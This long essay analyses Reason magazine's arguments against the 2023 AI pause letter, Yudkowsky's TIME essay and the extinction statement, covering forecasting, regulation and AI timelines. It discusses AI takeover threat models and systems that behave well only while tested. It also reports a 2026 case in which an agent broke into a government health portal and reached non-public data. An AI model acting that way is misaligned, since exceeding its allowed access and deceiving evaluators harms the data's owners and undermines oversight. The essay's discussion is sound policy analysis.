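# Reason magazine's replies to AI extinction warnings: the pause letter, Yudkowsky and the extinction statement

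## The three warnings of 2023 and the magazine that answered them

In the spring of 2023, researchers, executives and campaigners issued three public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause its largest projects for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of AI for two decades, replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too little and that such projects would have to stop worldwide. At the end of May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

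*Reason*, an American libertarian magazine, argued against the warnings. Its science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, criticized the pause letter the day after it became widely known, and the magazine returned to the subject several times that year and again in 2026.

Both sides use a few terms that need defining. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The term includes collapse because people might survive and still lose all say over their future. In a 2022 survey described in The New Atlantis, AI experts gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and conduct match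 what its makers, or humanity, intend. It is hard partly because engineers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its output improves, and they cannot reliably read its goals off those numbers afterwards.

### Reason and Ronald Bailey

The Reason Foundation publishes *Reason*, a libertarian magazine with the motto "Free Minds and Free Markets". Libertarians want the state to do little beyond protecting people's liberty and property, and tend to distrust laws that restrict a technology before it has done harm.

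Bailey had been writing about predictions of disaster, mostly environmental, for many years before he turned to these warnings. Penguin Random House, in *Ronald Bailey*, credits him with *Ecoscam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse*, and Reason lists *The End of Doom* (2015) first among his books. A critical review from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, *Does "The End of Doom" Have the Solution to Climate Change?*, summarizes the later book's thesis as the claim that the earth is correcting its own course and people need only let innovation flourish. The reviewer thought Bailey had brushed aside a great deal of peer-reviewed research. In 2023 Bailey took the same approach to AI. He compared the new warnings with old ones that had failed, and he trusted trial and error, by which he means learning a technology's dangers by releasing it in steps and correcting faults as they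 appear.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, but most readers first saw it a week later. The institute had circulated the letter under embargo, and someone shared it on social media too early. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admitted that false names had got onto the list of signers in the meantime and said it had since tightened its checks. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565.

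The pause letter's signers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang also signed. Few people from the leading AI companies signed it.

The signers called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the large language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Existing systems, including GPT-4, could stay in use, and the signers wanted research to continue on making them more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. They described the pause as "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever-larger models.

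The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance. Any system that followed the protocols was meant to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wanted developers to work with policymakers on slower measures, such as new regulators, tracking of large stores of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

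Bailey objected most to the test that the letter's signers set for later systems. They wrote that laboratories should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks will be manageable. They added that this confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects.

The pause letter's signers asked whether machines should flood public debate with propaganda, whether people should automate away even fulfilling jobs, and whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter does not use the word "extinction". The signers thought that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle such questions, especially during a race to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. OpenAI had written that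 at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signers replied, "That point is now." As precedents for restraint, they listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics.

### The TIME essay

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation devoted to alignment. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* dates his work on the problem to 2001 and calls him a widely acknowledged founder of the field. The institute's executive director, Nate Soares, signed the pause letter, but Yudkowsky did not. In his 29 March essay for TIME, he wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it".

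The letter's signers had written of "human-competitive" systems, whereas Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once a system is smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that cared about people was possible in principle, but that nobody knew how to build one, since current systems consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Under anything like present conditions, he argued, the likely result is a superintelligence that does not do what people want and is indifferent to them. It would not need to hate people to kill them, because their bodies are made of atoms it could use for something else. His argument does not depend on whether the AI is conscious. He compared a conflict between humanity and such an AI to the 11th century fighting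 the 21st. He also did not expect the AI to stay inside computers for long. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and he thought an AI with only an internet connection could use these laboratories to build artificial life.

Yudkowsky's next argument bears directly on Bailey's trial and error. In other fields people fail, learn and try again, but with superintelligence, he wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead." He argued that the methods have to work on the first attempt that matters, which he called an extraordinary thing to ask of any science, and he saw no sign of adequate preparation. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to reach the systems of 2023, and he thought it reasonable to expect 30 years or more of work on making a superintelligence safe, even if "safe" meant only that it would leave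 some people alive. He said OpenAI planned to have some future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all.

Yudkowsky argued that the halt must be worldwide. Many researchers expect a catastrophe, he claimed, but they keep working because each believes the others will go on regardless. A ban in one country would let the work move to another. He asked for an indefinite moratorium on large training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips on which laboratories train their models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. He might have allowed one exemption, for systems that work solely on biology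 and biotechnology and never learn to talk or plan, but he would have dropped it if it complicated matters at all.

The sentence about airstrikes, which is part of this passage on enforcement, presupposes a multinational agreement and applies where intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster. In that case, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if reducing the risk from large training runs required it.

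Some people took this as a call for nuclear strikes, which Yudkowsky denied on 31 March. He explained that the allies would destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, so the nuclear risk would come from retaliation. He still supported the taboo on first use. He granted that most treaties bind only their signatories and that attacking an outsider would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. On 30 March he had replied to critics, including self-described libertarians, who called the proposal violent. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, but that lawful force differs from unlawful force. He said he had been open about what enforcing the treaty could involve so that honest opponents could argue that it was not worth it. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

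### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. In its one sentence, the signers declare that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", together with work on other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble on the signature page, the organisation explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

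The extinction statement was news because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included the chief executives of three leading AI laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, also signed this statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on neural networks. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350. Roose also noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and headed AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of release, nor had any other Meta leader.

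According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), Altman had not signed the pause letter and had criticised it for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He could sign the new text because it proposes no policy, whether a pause, a regulator or a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and the remedies, and thought "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

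Proposals came separately from the statement, and signing it committed nobody to them. In the week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A week after it, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported the center's support for holding developers legally liable for harm and for keeping humans able to override an AI's decisions.

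### Reason's pieces by date

*Reason* published its answers over nearly three years. None of its writers mentions the extinction statement in the four articles below, although two of the articles appeared after it.

- 30 March 2023: in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023), Bailey argues that the six-month pause is a bad idea and would not work anyway.
- May 2023 issue: Bailey and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debate the motion that AI should be regulated. Bailey, in *Debate*, calls for a ban on real-time facial recognition by government agents, while Hanson thinks it too early to regulate AI itself. Neither of them names the pause letter or Yudkowsky.
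- Spring 2023, probably early May: in a livestream, Reason's *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, Zach Weissmueller of *Reason* interviews Hanson, who opposes a pause, and Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who supports one. The approximate date follows from the announcement, *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, which refers to the White House's summons to AI executives and to more than 27,000 signatures.
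- 22 June 2023, for the July issue: Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, restates his case against the pause letter and takes in the TIME essay.
- 31 January 2026, for the February/March issue: Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares renew the call for a halt. Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency.

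## Ronald Bailey's case against a six-month pause

Bailey's two articles on the pause letter, published on 30 March and 22 June 2023, make largely the same argument. He says the letter's signers demand nearly perfect foresight before anyone may build a powerful AI system. He argues that people lack such foresight, as a long record of failed predictions shows, and that they make technology safe by trial and error, as OpenAI was already doing. In the March article alone, he also argues that a moratorium would delay the benefits of AI while adding little safety, and that China would not join it. In the later article, a column for the July issue, he uses that space for the failed predictions.

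### The demand for foresight

The signers' test for later systems was confidence that their effects would be positive and their risks manageable. Bailey wrote that this "amounts to a requirement for nearly perfect foresight". That overstates the test, because people can be confident without being certain, and can manage a risk without predicting exactly how it will turn out. Bailey also left out the signers' proviso that the confidence required should grow with a system's potential effects.

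Still, other readers found the test too strict. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter but, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, called its burden of proof his biggest worry because it seemed "not so far from a de facto ban". He would have asked developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish risk assessments before releasing it. Bloomberg's editors, whom the policy analyst Adam Thierer quotes with approval on the Technology Liberation Front blog, called the signers' test "a formula for outright stagnation".

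Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI, asked the signers whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, and how they would know when it was safe to resume. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he granted that people who share Yudkowsky's view have answers. They think AI differs from the printing press because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and they would resume once researchers could explain mathematically why a system will do nothing bad. Aaronson was more puzzled by signers who had ridiculed both GPT's abilities and talk of an AI apocalypse.

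These objections apply to the test, which was to govern what came after the pause. A reader could reject the test and still want the six-month pause, which is roughly the position Mowshowitz reached.

### The forecasts that failed

In the July column, Bailey cites four predictions of disaster to support his low opinion of human foresight. The first is from Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons. In a 1963 Playboy interview, *Bertrand Russell*, he said that humanity might well become extinct before the end of the century and put the odds at "about three to one against survival". Bailey reports this correctly, but he could have used a worse prediction from the same interview. In October 1961, Russell had told a rally in London that it would take luck for any of them to survive another year.

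Russell's odds look like a strong feeling expressed as numbers. In 1959 he had called the chances of extinction and survival even, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 131490* (2017), an entry in the catalogue of his archive. When Playboy asked how destructive a nuclear war would be, he estimated that it would kill at least half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe and Britain. That would be an immense catastrophe, but most of humanity would survive.

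In testimony to the House of Representatives, Bailey (2004) quoted the biologist Paul Ehrlich's failed forecast, from his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, that in the 1970s hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Forecasters can often say that their warning prevented a disaster, but with those words Ehrlich had ruled out that defence in advance. In Reason's *Earth Day, Then and Now* (2000), Bailey reported that food per person had risen by 26 percent since 1970. He was no softer in his obituary of Ehrlich, which heads Reason's *Extinction* page for March 2026 and describes Ehrlich as "never right but never in doubt".

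Bailey's species forecast is secondhand. Senator Gaylord Nelson wrote in *Look* magazine in 1970 that S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 to 80 percent of living animal species to be extinct in 25 years. That means by 1995, earlier than Bailey's "before 2000," but the forecast failed on either date. The World Conservation Union's 1994 figures, which Bailey cited in Reason, total 626 known extinctions of animals, including insects, since 1600. Known extinctions understate the real number, but hardly by enough to make Ripley's forecast correct.

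Bailey is least reliable on the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell. In March he wrote that world oil production had "failed to peak in 2006", and in July that Campbell had predicted a peak around 2022. Both times he quoted Campbell's list of consequences: "war, starvation, economic recession, possibly even the extinction of homo sapiens". The list comes from a 2002 interview, republished as Ruppert's *Peak Oil* (2004), in which Campbell called the peak imminent but named no year. Campbell also said there that physical shortage was about 20 years away, and Bailey may have taken 2022 from that. The 2006 date may come from 2005, when Campbell thought conventional oil could peak "perhaps even next year" (Taipei Times, 2005).

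Campbell made other forecasts in 2002. In *Peak Oil*, Campbell (2002) suggested that 2000 might prove to have been the peak, and added, "let us not be too alarmist". *A dire forecast on oil supplies* (Stanley, 2002) reports that he told a conference in May that the peak would come by 2010. So Bailey is right that Campbell kept getting it wrong, but neither of the dates Bailey gives matches what Campbell said in the interview. Bailey also could not have known by June 2023 that a forecast for 2022 had failed, because a peak in production becomes clear only after some years of decline.

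### How much the failures count

Because Russell gave odds, one can work out how far his failure should lower anyone's estimate of the danger he described. Three to one against survival leaves a one in four chance of surviving. Compare this with the view that there was no danger at all, on which survival was certain. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, says to multiply the odds one gave the two views beforehand by the ratio of the chances they gave to what then happened:

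odds after = odds before × (1 ÷ ¼) = odds before × 4

Humanity's survival was therefore only four times as likely if there was no danger as it was if Russell was right. By the end of the century, someone who had thought the two views equally likely in 1963 should still have given Russell's a one in five chance of being right.

Survival counts even less against milder warnings. It counts against Russell's even odds of 1959 by two to one. It would count against a forecast of a 10 percent risk, the median answer in the 2022 survey of AI experts, by about 1.1 to one, because such a forecast puts the chance of survival at 90 percent. But if Ehrlich was 99 percent sure of his forecast, the absence of famine on the scale he predicted counts against him by about a hundred to one. Bailey's method therefore works poorly on warnings of a moderate chance, though it works well on confident predictions.

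If Russell had been right, nobody would have been alive to say so. Any living author's list of extinction forecasts will therefore consist entirely of failures, however large the risk was. On one view, survivors can learn nothing from their own survival, and the four to one shrinks to one to one. This objection doesn't apply to Ehrlich's or Ripley's forecasts, since plenty of people would have lived to record a famine or the loss of most animal species.

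Bailey would probably reply that he is judging a kind of forecaster, and that one calculation about Russell doesn't address the pattern. If people who predict catastrophe are repeatedly wrong on unrelated subjects, a new prediction of catastrophe does deserve some discount. But the size of that discount also depends on how often such forecasters have been right, and Bailey chose his examples because they failed. He had reported a success himself in his 2006 Reason article *Peak Oil Panic*, noting that the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted in 1956 that oil production in the lower 48 American states would peak around 1970. Hubbert's later forecast, of a world peak around 2000, was less accurate.

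Bailey's explanation of the failed forecasts also applies poorly to AI. In 2000 he argued that environmental forecasters had underestimated human inventiveness, because new crops and methods had raised yields faster than population grew. With AI, the feared danger comes from the invention itself, so someone who underestimates how fast researchers will find new ideas will also underestimate how soon they build a system they cannot control.

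Poor foresight is a problem for optimists too. In March, Bailey's list of failed predictions included some that were too optimistic about technology, such as colonies on the moon in the 1970s, a world that gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and 10 million driverless cars. If nobody can foresee what advanced AI will do, nobody can know in advance that it will be safe. Bailey also relies on foresight when he writes that a moratorium would "certainly" delay benefits and that "surely" AI will be safer in Western hands.

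Russell had a rule for acting under this kind of ignorance. He argues in his autobiography, in a passage reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes* on the Portal Site for Russellian in Japan, that human extermination is the worst possible result, so even a small probability of it should deter people from any policy that allows it. But someone can allege a small probability of disaster about almost anything, and Aaronson's question of when the caution would end has no obvious answer under this rule.

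### Trial and error

If people cannot see dangers coming, they have to find them by experience. Bailey held up OpenAI as an example. Altman had written in February 2023 that the company would learn "by deploying less powerful versions of the technology", to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Faults would then show up while systems were still too weak to do great harm. Bailey thought this was the usual and proper way to gain knowledge.

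Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and developers find and correct them before a stronger system arrives. In the spring of 2023 there was reason to doubt that developers had enough time. Aaronson describes an academic colleague, long sceptical of AI doom, who signed the pause letter because GPT-4 had made papers on ChatGPT's safety obsolete within a few months. Mowshowitz describes the tests that the Alignment Research Center ran on GPT-4 to see whether it could be dangerous. The final model was substantially more capable than the version tested, and less than two weeks after releasing it OpenAI added plug-ins, which connect the model to other software. A six-month pause might have let safety research and testing catch up, which would have helped trial and error.

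The pause might also have had the opposite effect. If laboratories stop training while chips and methods keep improving, the first system they train afterwards may be a bigger jump than any they would otherwise have made, and Bailey's method depends on small steps. Mowshowitz counts this among the reasonable objections to a pause, though he doubts that six months is long enough for it to matter. Bailey does not raise this objection, which is arguably better than some of those he does raise.

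Aaronson wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to persuade him to support a pause. This trial-and-error approach to policy suits harms that begin on a small scale, but it would be no use against a system whose first serious failure killed everyone. Yudkowsky feared such a failure, and Altman, in wanting to minimise "one shot" scenarios, accepted that they could occur. Bailey answered in July that GPT-4 was not a superintelligence and could reason only when someone prompted it. This was a fair reason for calm about GPT-4, but the signers were content to leave GPT-4 in use and wanted to stop the training of its successors. Developers have since built agents that work through long tasks after a single instruction.

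OpenAI's plan was also closer to the signers' than Bailey implied, and the two sides disagreed mainly about timing. In the statement Bailey quoted, OpenAI had suggested, besides independent review, that the most advanced developers might one day have to slow the growth in the computing power they use for training. Bailey left this out. The signers had answered the same statement with "That point is now".

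Bailey had cited Altman in support of learning by release, but Altman later moved closer to the pause letter's position. In November 2026, The Next Web reported that he and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This resembles the pause letter's test, applied in stages. The proposal does not show that a halt in 2023 would have been wise, and a defender of Bailey could say that three more years of experience had taught OpenAI where the limits belong.

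### What a delay would cost

Bailey wrote in March that a moratorium would delay "possibly quite substantial" benefits while "doubtfully increasing A.I. safety", but he gave no figures. Mowshowitz expected a pause to slow progress very little, because laboratories could go on gathering data, refining GPT-4 and building products on it, and then train its successor six months later with better methods. For the same reason, he expected little direct gain in safety. He valued the pause almost entirely as practice in cooperation, reasoning that laboratories that had stopped together once would find it easier to do so when it mattered. Bloomberg's editors also thought six months would do little to halt progress, and they worried that a pause would turn into general opposition to progress.

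Zach Weissmueller, who had hosted *Reason*'s livestream on the pause, offered a precedent for that worry in a short 2024 essay comparing AI with nuclear power. It was written for *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others. He argued that America had in effect paused nuclear power for nearly half a century through extremely cautious regulation. Between 1967 and 1979, 48 American reactors went from breaking ground to producing power. The two newest, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, were the first built from scratch since 1974. They took almost 17 years, cost more than $28 billion and bankrupted their developer. He blamed the rules that followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. He wrote that the world ended up with "too many nuclear weapons, and not enough nuclear power", and he feared that governments would likewise hold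 back useful AI while keeping destructive AI for themselves. He called destructive AI under state control "a credible existential threat".

The comparison with nuclear power gives Bailey's point about delay the historical example it lacked, and it shows how a restriction can remain after the reason for it has passed. But it is awkward support for trial and error. Nobody had paused nuclear power in advance. Engineers built reactors, one of them failed, and the country learned from the failure, though in Weissmueller's view it reacted much too harshly. If he is right, learning from accidents can also lead to decades of stagnation, and a developer who fears overregulation has a reason to want dangerous faults found before release.

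Weissmueller would prefer light regulation with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. Thierer, on the Technology Liberation Front blog, similarly wants to rely on consumer protection, civil rights law and product recalls, and to add new rules when actual problems arise. The pause letter's signers also asked for liability for harm caused by AI. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid injuring their customers, but it does much less to prevent a disaster that would leave no court to award damages or would be too large for any company to pay for.

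No pause came, so nobody has been able to measure what one would have cost or what researchers would have done with the time.

### China

In March Bailey thought China's government and developers were unlikely to agree to a moratorium, and argued that powerful AI was more likely to be developed safely in American and European laboratories than under authoritarian regimes. He wrote that the signers had called for American and European governments to impose the moratorium, but the signers had named no countries and wanted all key actors to take part. Bailey was therefore arguing against a one-sided pause that the signers had not proposed, although it may well have been the only kind they could have got.

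Stopping for six months while rivals kept working would take away a quarter of a laboratory's lead if it were two years ahead, and all of it if it were six months ahead. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. An American pause of six months might now use up most of the lead or all of it, so this objection is a serious one.

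The same small gap makes American leadership less of a safeguard than Bailey supposed. If systems above some level of ability are dangerous, Chinese laboratories will reach that level within months of American ones, however careful the Americans are. In that case, only an agreement that includes China would help. Mowshowitz thought an agreement about training had the best prospects, because large training runs are slow and expensive and need a lot of specialised equipment, whereas a small group can easily build on a finished model. Bailey offered no evidence about what the Chinese government would accept.

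### The extinction statement

Bailey does not mention the extinction statement in his July column, perhaps because printed magazines have a long lead time. Most of his case would not have applied to it. The signers did not ask for a pause, so there was no delay to count and no moratorium for China to refuse. They also did not set a test that would have required foresight from developers.

Bailey's argument from failed forecasts would still apply. Ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war means judging a future danger, and he could say that people judge such dangers badly. He could also accept the ranking and argue that gradual release is the best way to reduce the risk. Altman appears to have believed something like this, since the Center for AI Safety counted him among the signers only months after he set out the gradual-release policy that Bailey praised. The mention of nuclear war would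 have been harder for Bailey to answer, because Russell's forecast about it failed and yet few people have concluded that nuclear war is not worth preventing.

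## Robin Hanson's case against regulating AI early

Bailey opposed the pause but was willing to support a different restriction on AI. In *Reason*'s May 2023 issue, he argued for the motion that AI should be regulated, and Robin Hanson argued against it. They hardly disagreed, because Bailey wrote about what governments might do with AI, and Hanson about what AI systems might do on their own.

### Bailey's exception for facial recognition

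Bailey wanted to ban government agents from using AI to recognise faces in live video. His main example was China, which had more than 500 million surveillance cameras. Many of them matched pedestrians and drivers against national registries of photographs and licence plates, and Chinese police had recently used such data to detain and question people who had protested against COVID-19 lockdowns. The United States had an estimated 85 million cameras, and San Francisco had just authorised its police to request access to private live feeds. Bailey feared that without a ban Americans would drift into "turnkey totalitarianism". He backed a 2021 bill by Senator Ed Markey and others that would forbid federal agencies to use biometric surveillance, including information from systems run by others.

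This is consistent with his opposition to a pause, which would have stopped private developers from building something whose dangers they could only guess at. The ban would instead stop the state from using an existing tool that another government has already abused.

But Bailey also accepted a kind of test that he rejected in the pause letter. The UN's human rights office had called for moratoriums on such technology until there was a guarantee that governments and companies could not use it to violate human rights, and Bailey called this a good idea. Nobody could give that guarantee without foresight, and it is stricter than the pause letter's standard, which was only confidence. He could defend the difference by saying that people cannot opt out of police surveillance, but the pause letter's signers could say the same about a superintelligence.

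### Hanson's four arguments

In 1983, aged 24, Hanson read reports that machines could diagnose as well as doctors and would soon replace people altogether. He believed them, so he left graduate school and spent nine years on AI research. Those forecasts were wrong, as were similar ones about the machines of the 1830s, 1930s and 1960s. In 2023 he thought human-level AI was probably still "many decades" away.

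Hanson accepted that an AI doing a person's job should follow the same rules as that person, which would, for example, bar an AI without enough expertise from giving medical advice. But he objected to regulating AI systems more strictly than comparable humans, and gave four reasons.

Hanson's first argument was that AI is basically mathematics and software, which governments mostly leave alone unless it controls something dangerous, such as a bank, a plane or a medical device. This doesn't show that the custom suits AI. The exception could also become very broad, since an AI that can use a computer can reach many of the things computers control.

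He then argued that developers test software in the laboratory and monitor it in use more closely than the makers of most other products do, because doing so is cheap. He saw no reason why AI should be riskier. One reason it could be is that developers cannot inspect a trained system's goals as they can ordinary code. A capable system might also behave well only while someone is testing it. In a longer Quillette essay that spring, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson replied to this concern that people also deceive when they can get away with it, which is why employers and others test them in unusual situations. His answer is reasonable as long as the testers can keep up with the system.

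His third argument was that software failures mainly hurt the seller and its customers, who therefore have strong reasons to prevent them. He thought regulation works best when it protects third parties. In Quillette he added that if failures could hurt third parties more than the makers, the law should extend liability to cover that harm and perhaps require insurance.

Finally, Hanson argued that safety rules work best when regulators understand clearly how things typically fail, and that they usually learn this by trial and error. In 2023 hardly anybody had that understanding of future AI. This is probably his best argument, because rules written for imagined failures can burden harmless uses and miss the real dangers. However, it is a much stronger argument against detailed safety standards than against rules that would supply the missing knowledge, such as a duty to report accidents.

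Hanson's case is also an argument for waiting, which has to end at some point. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources elsewhere in the meantime. He expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late.

### The Medicare breach

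In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions) got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported that the agent was working on a health research task and reached data that was not public. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said was "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). He considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026).

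The Australian government was an outsider, so the breach is a small counterexample to Hanson's third argument, but it doesn't show that outsiders bear most of the harm from faulty AI. The breach also embarrassed OpenAI publicly, and Hanson had listed public embarrassment among the things that keep AI suppliers careful.

The delay is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument. Liability and embarrassment restrain a company only if the people it has harmed find out. Regulators could require developers to promptly tell the owner of any system their agents break into without understanding why agents do such things, so Hanson's fourth argument gives little reason to postpone such a rule. The breach is also a fair example of the concrete signs he had said he was waiting for.

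### How long there is to wait

Hanson and Jaan Tallinn took opposite sides on *Reason*'s livestream about the pause. In a passage *Reason* used to introduce his view, Hanson wrote that most people have always feared change and would have voted against most of it had they understood what was coming. His example was nuclear energy, which the public had pictured vividly fifty years earlier and "basically voted no" on. He called this attitude "future fear". It may well explain why warnings about AI spread so easily, but a warning that appeals to a common fear can still be correct.

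Tallinn made his own case in another interview that spring, Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. He said that people in the competing laboratories already talked sensibly about the need to coordinate and be careful, but never said when they would do it. He thought a pause would give companies a reason to work out how to run their experiments more responsibly. Tallinn's complaint about timing also applies to Hanson, who said that 2023 was too early but didn't say what would make a later year the right one.

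This would matter less if human-level AI were many decades away. Counting from 2023, "many decades" means about 2050 at the earliest, and several forecasters now expect it sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil is one of the more cautious forecasters. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he had earlier expected American economic growth to stay below 5 percent a year until 2055 or 2060, although that is a different milestone. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which is about software engineering, raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around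 15 percent to a little under 30.

Hanson could reply that he heard excited forecasts in 1983 too, and that people are bad at judging such timetables. The forecasts do change a lot. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

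Measurements are better evidence, but they also need care. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity measures roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of an unfamiliar text, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

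That doesn't mean AI in general is improving seven times as fast. The pseudonymous writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, part of the jump is OpenAI catching up. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no such break in their trends.

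None of this shows when human-level AI will arrive. But someone who still thinks in late 2026 that it is "many decades" away needs a reason to expect progress to stall, and the fact that earlier forecasts were wrong isn't one.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that within the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Doubling every three months would make the economy sixteen times larger in a year, compared with growth of about 5 percent now. Regulators who waited for the transition to show how AI typically fails would have roughly ten years to learn.

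### Foom and the chain of assumptions

The main argument Hanson could find for extra regulation was the fear of "foom", in which an AI improves itself from modest ability to overwhelming power within hours or days. In his version, an AI just smart enough to manage one building becomes able to conquer the world in about an hour. He thought this was possible in theory but too extreme to worry about much yet, because several things would have to happen together.

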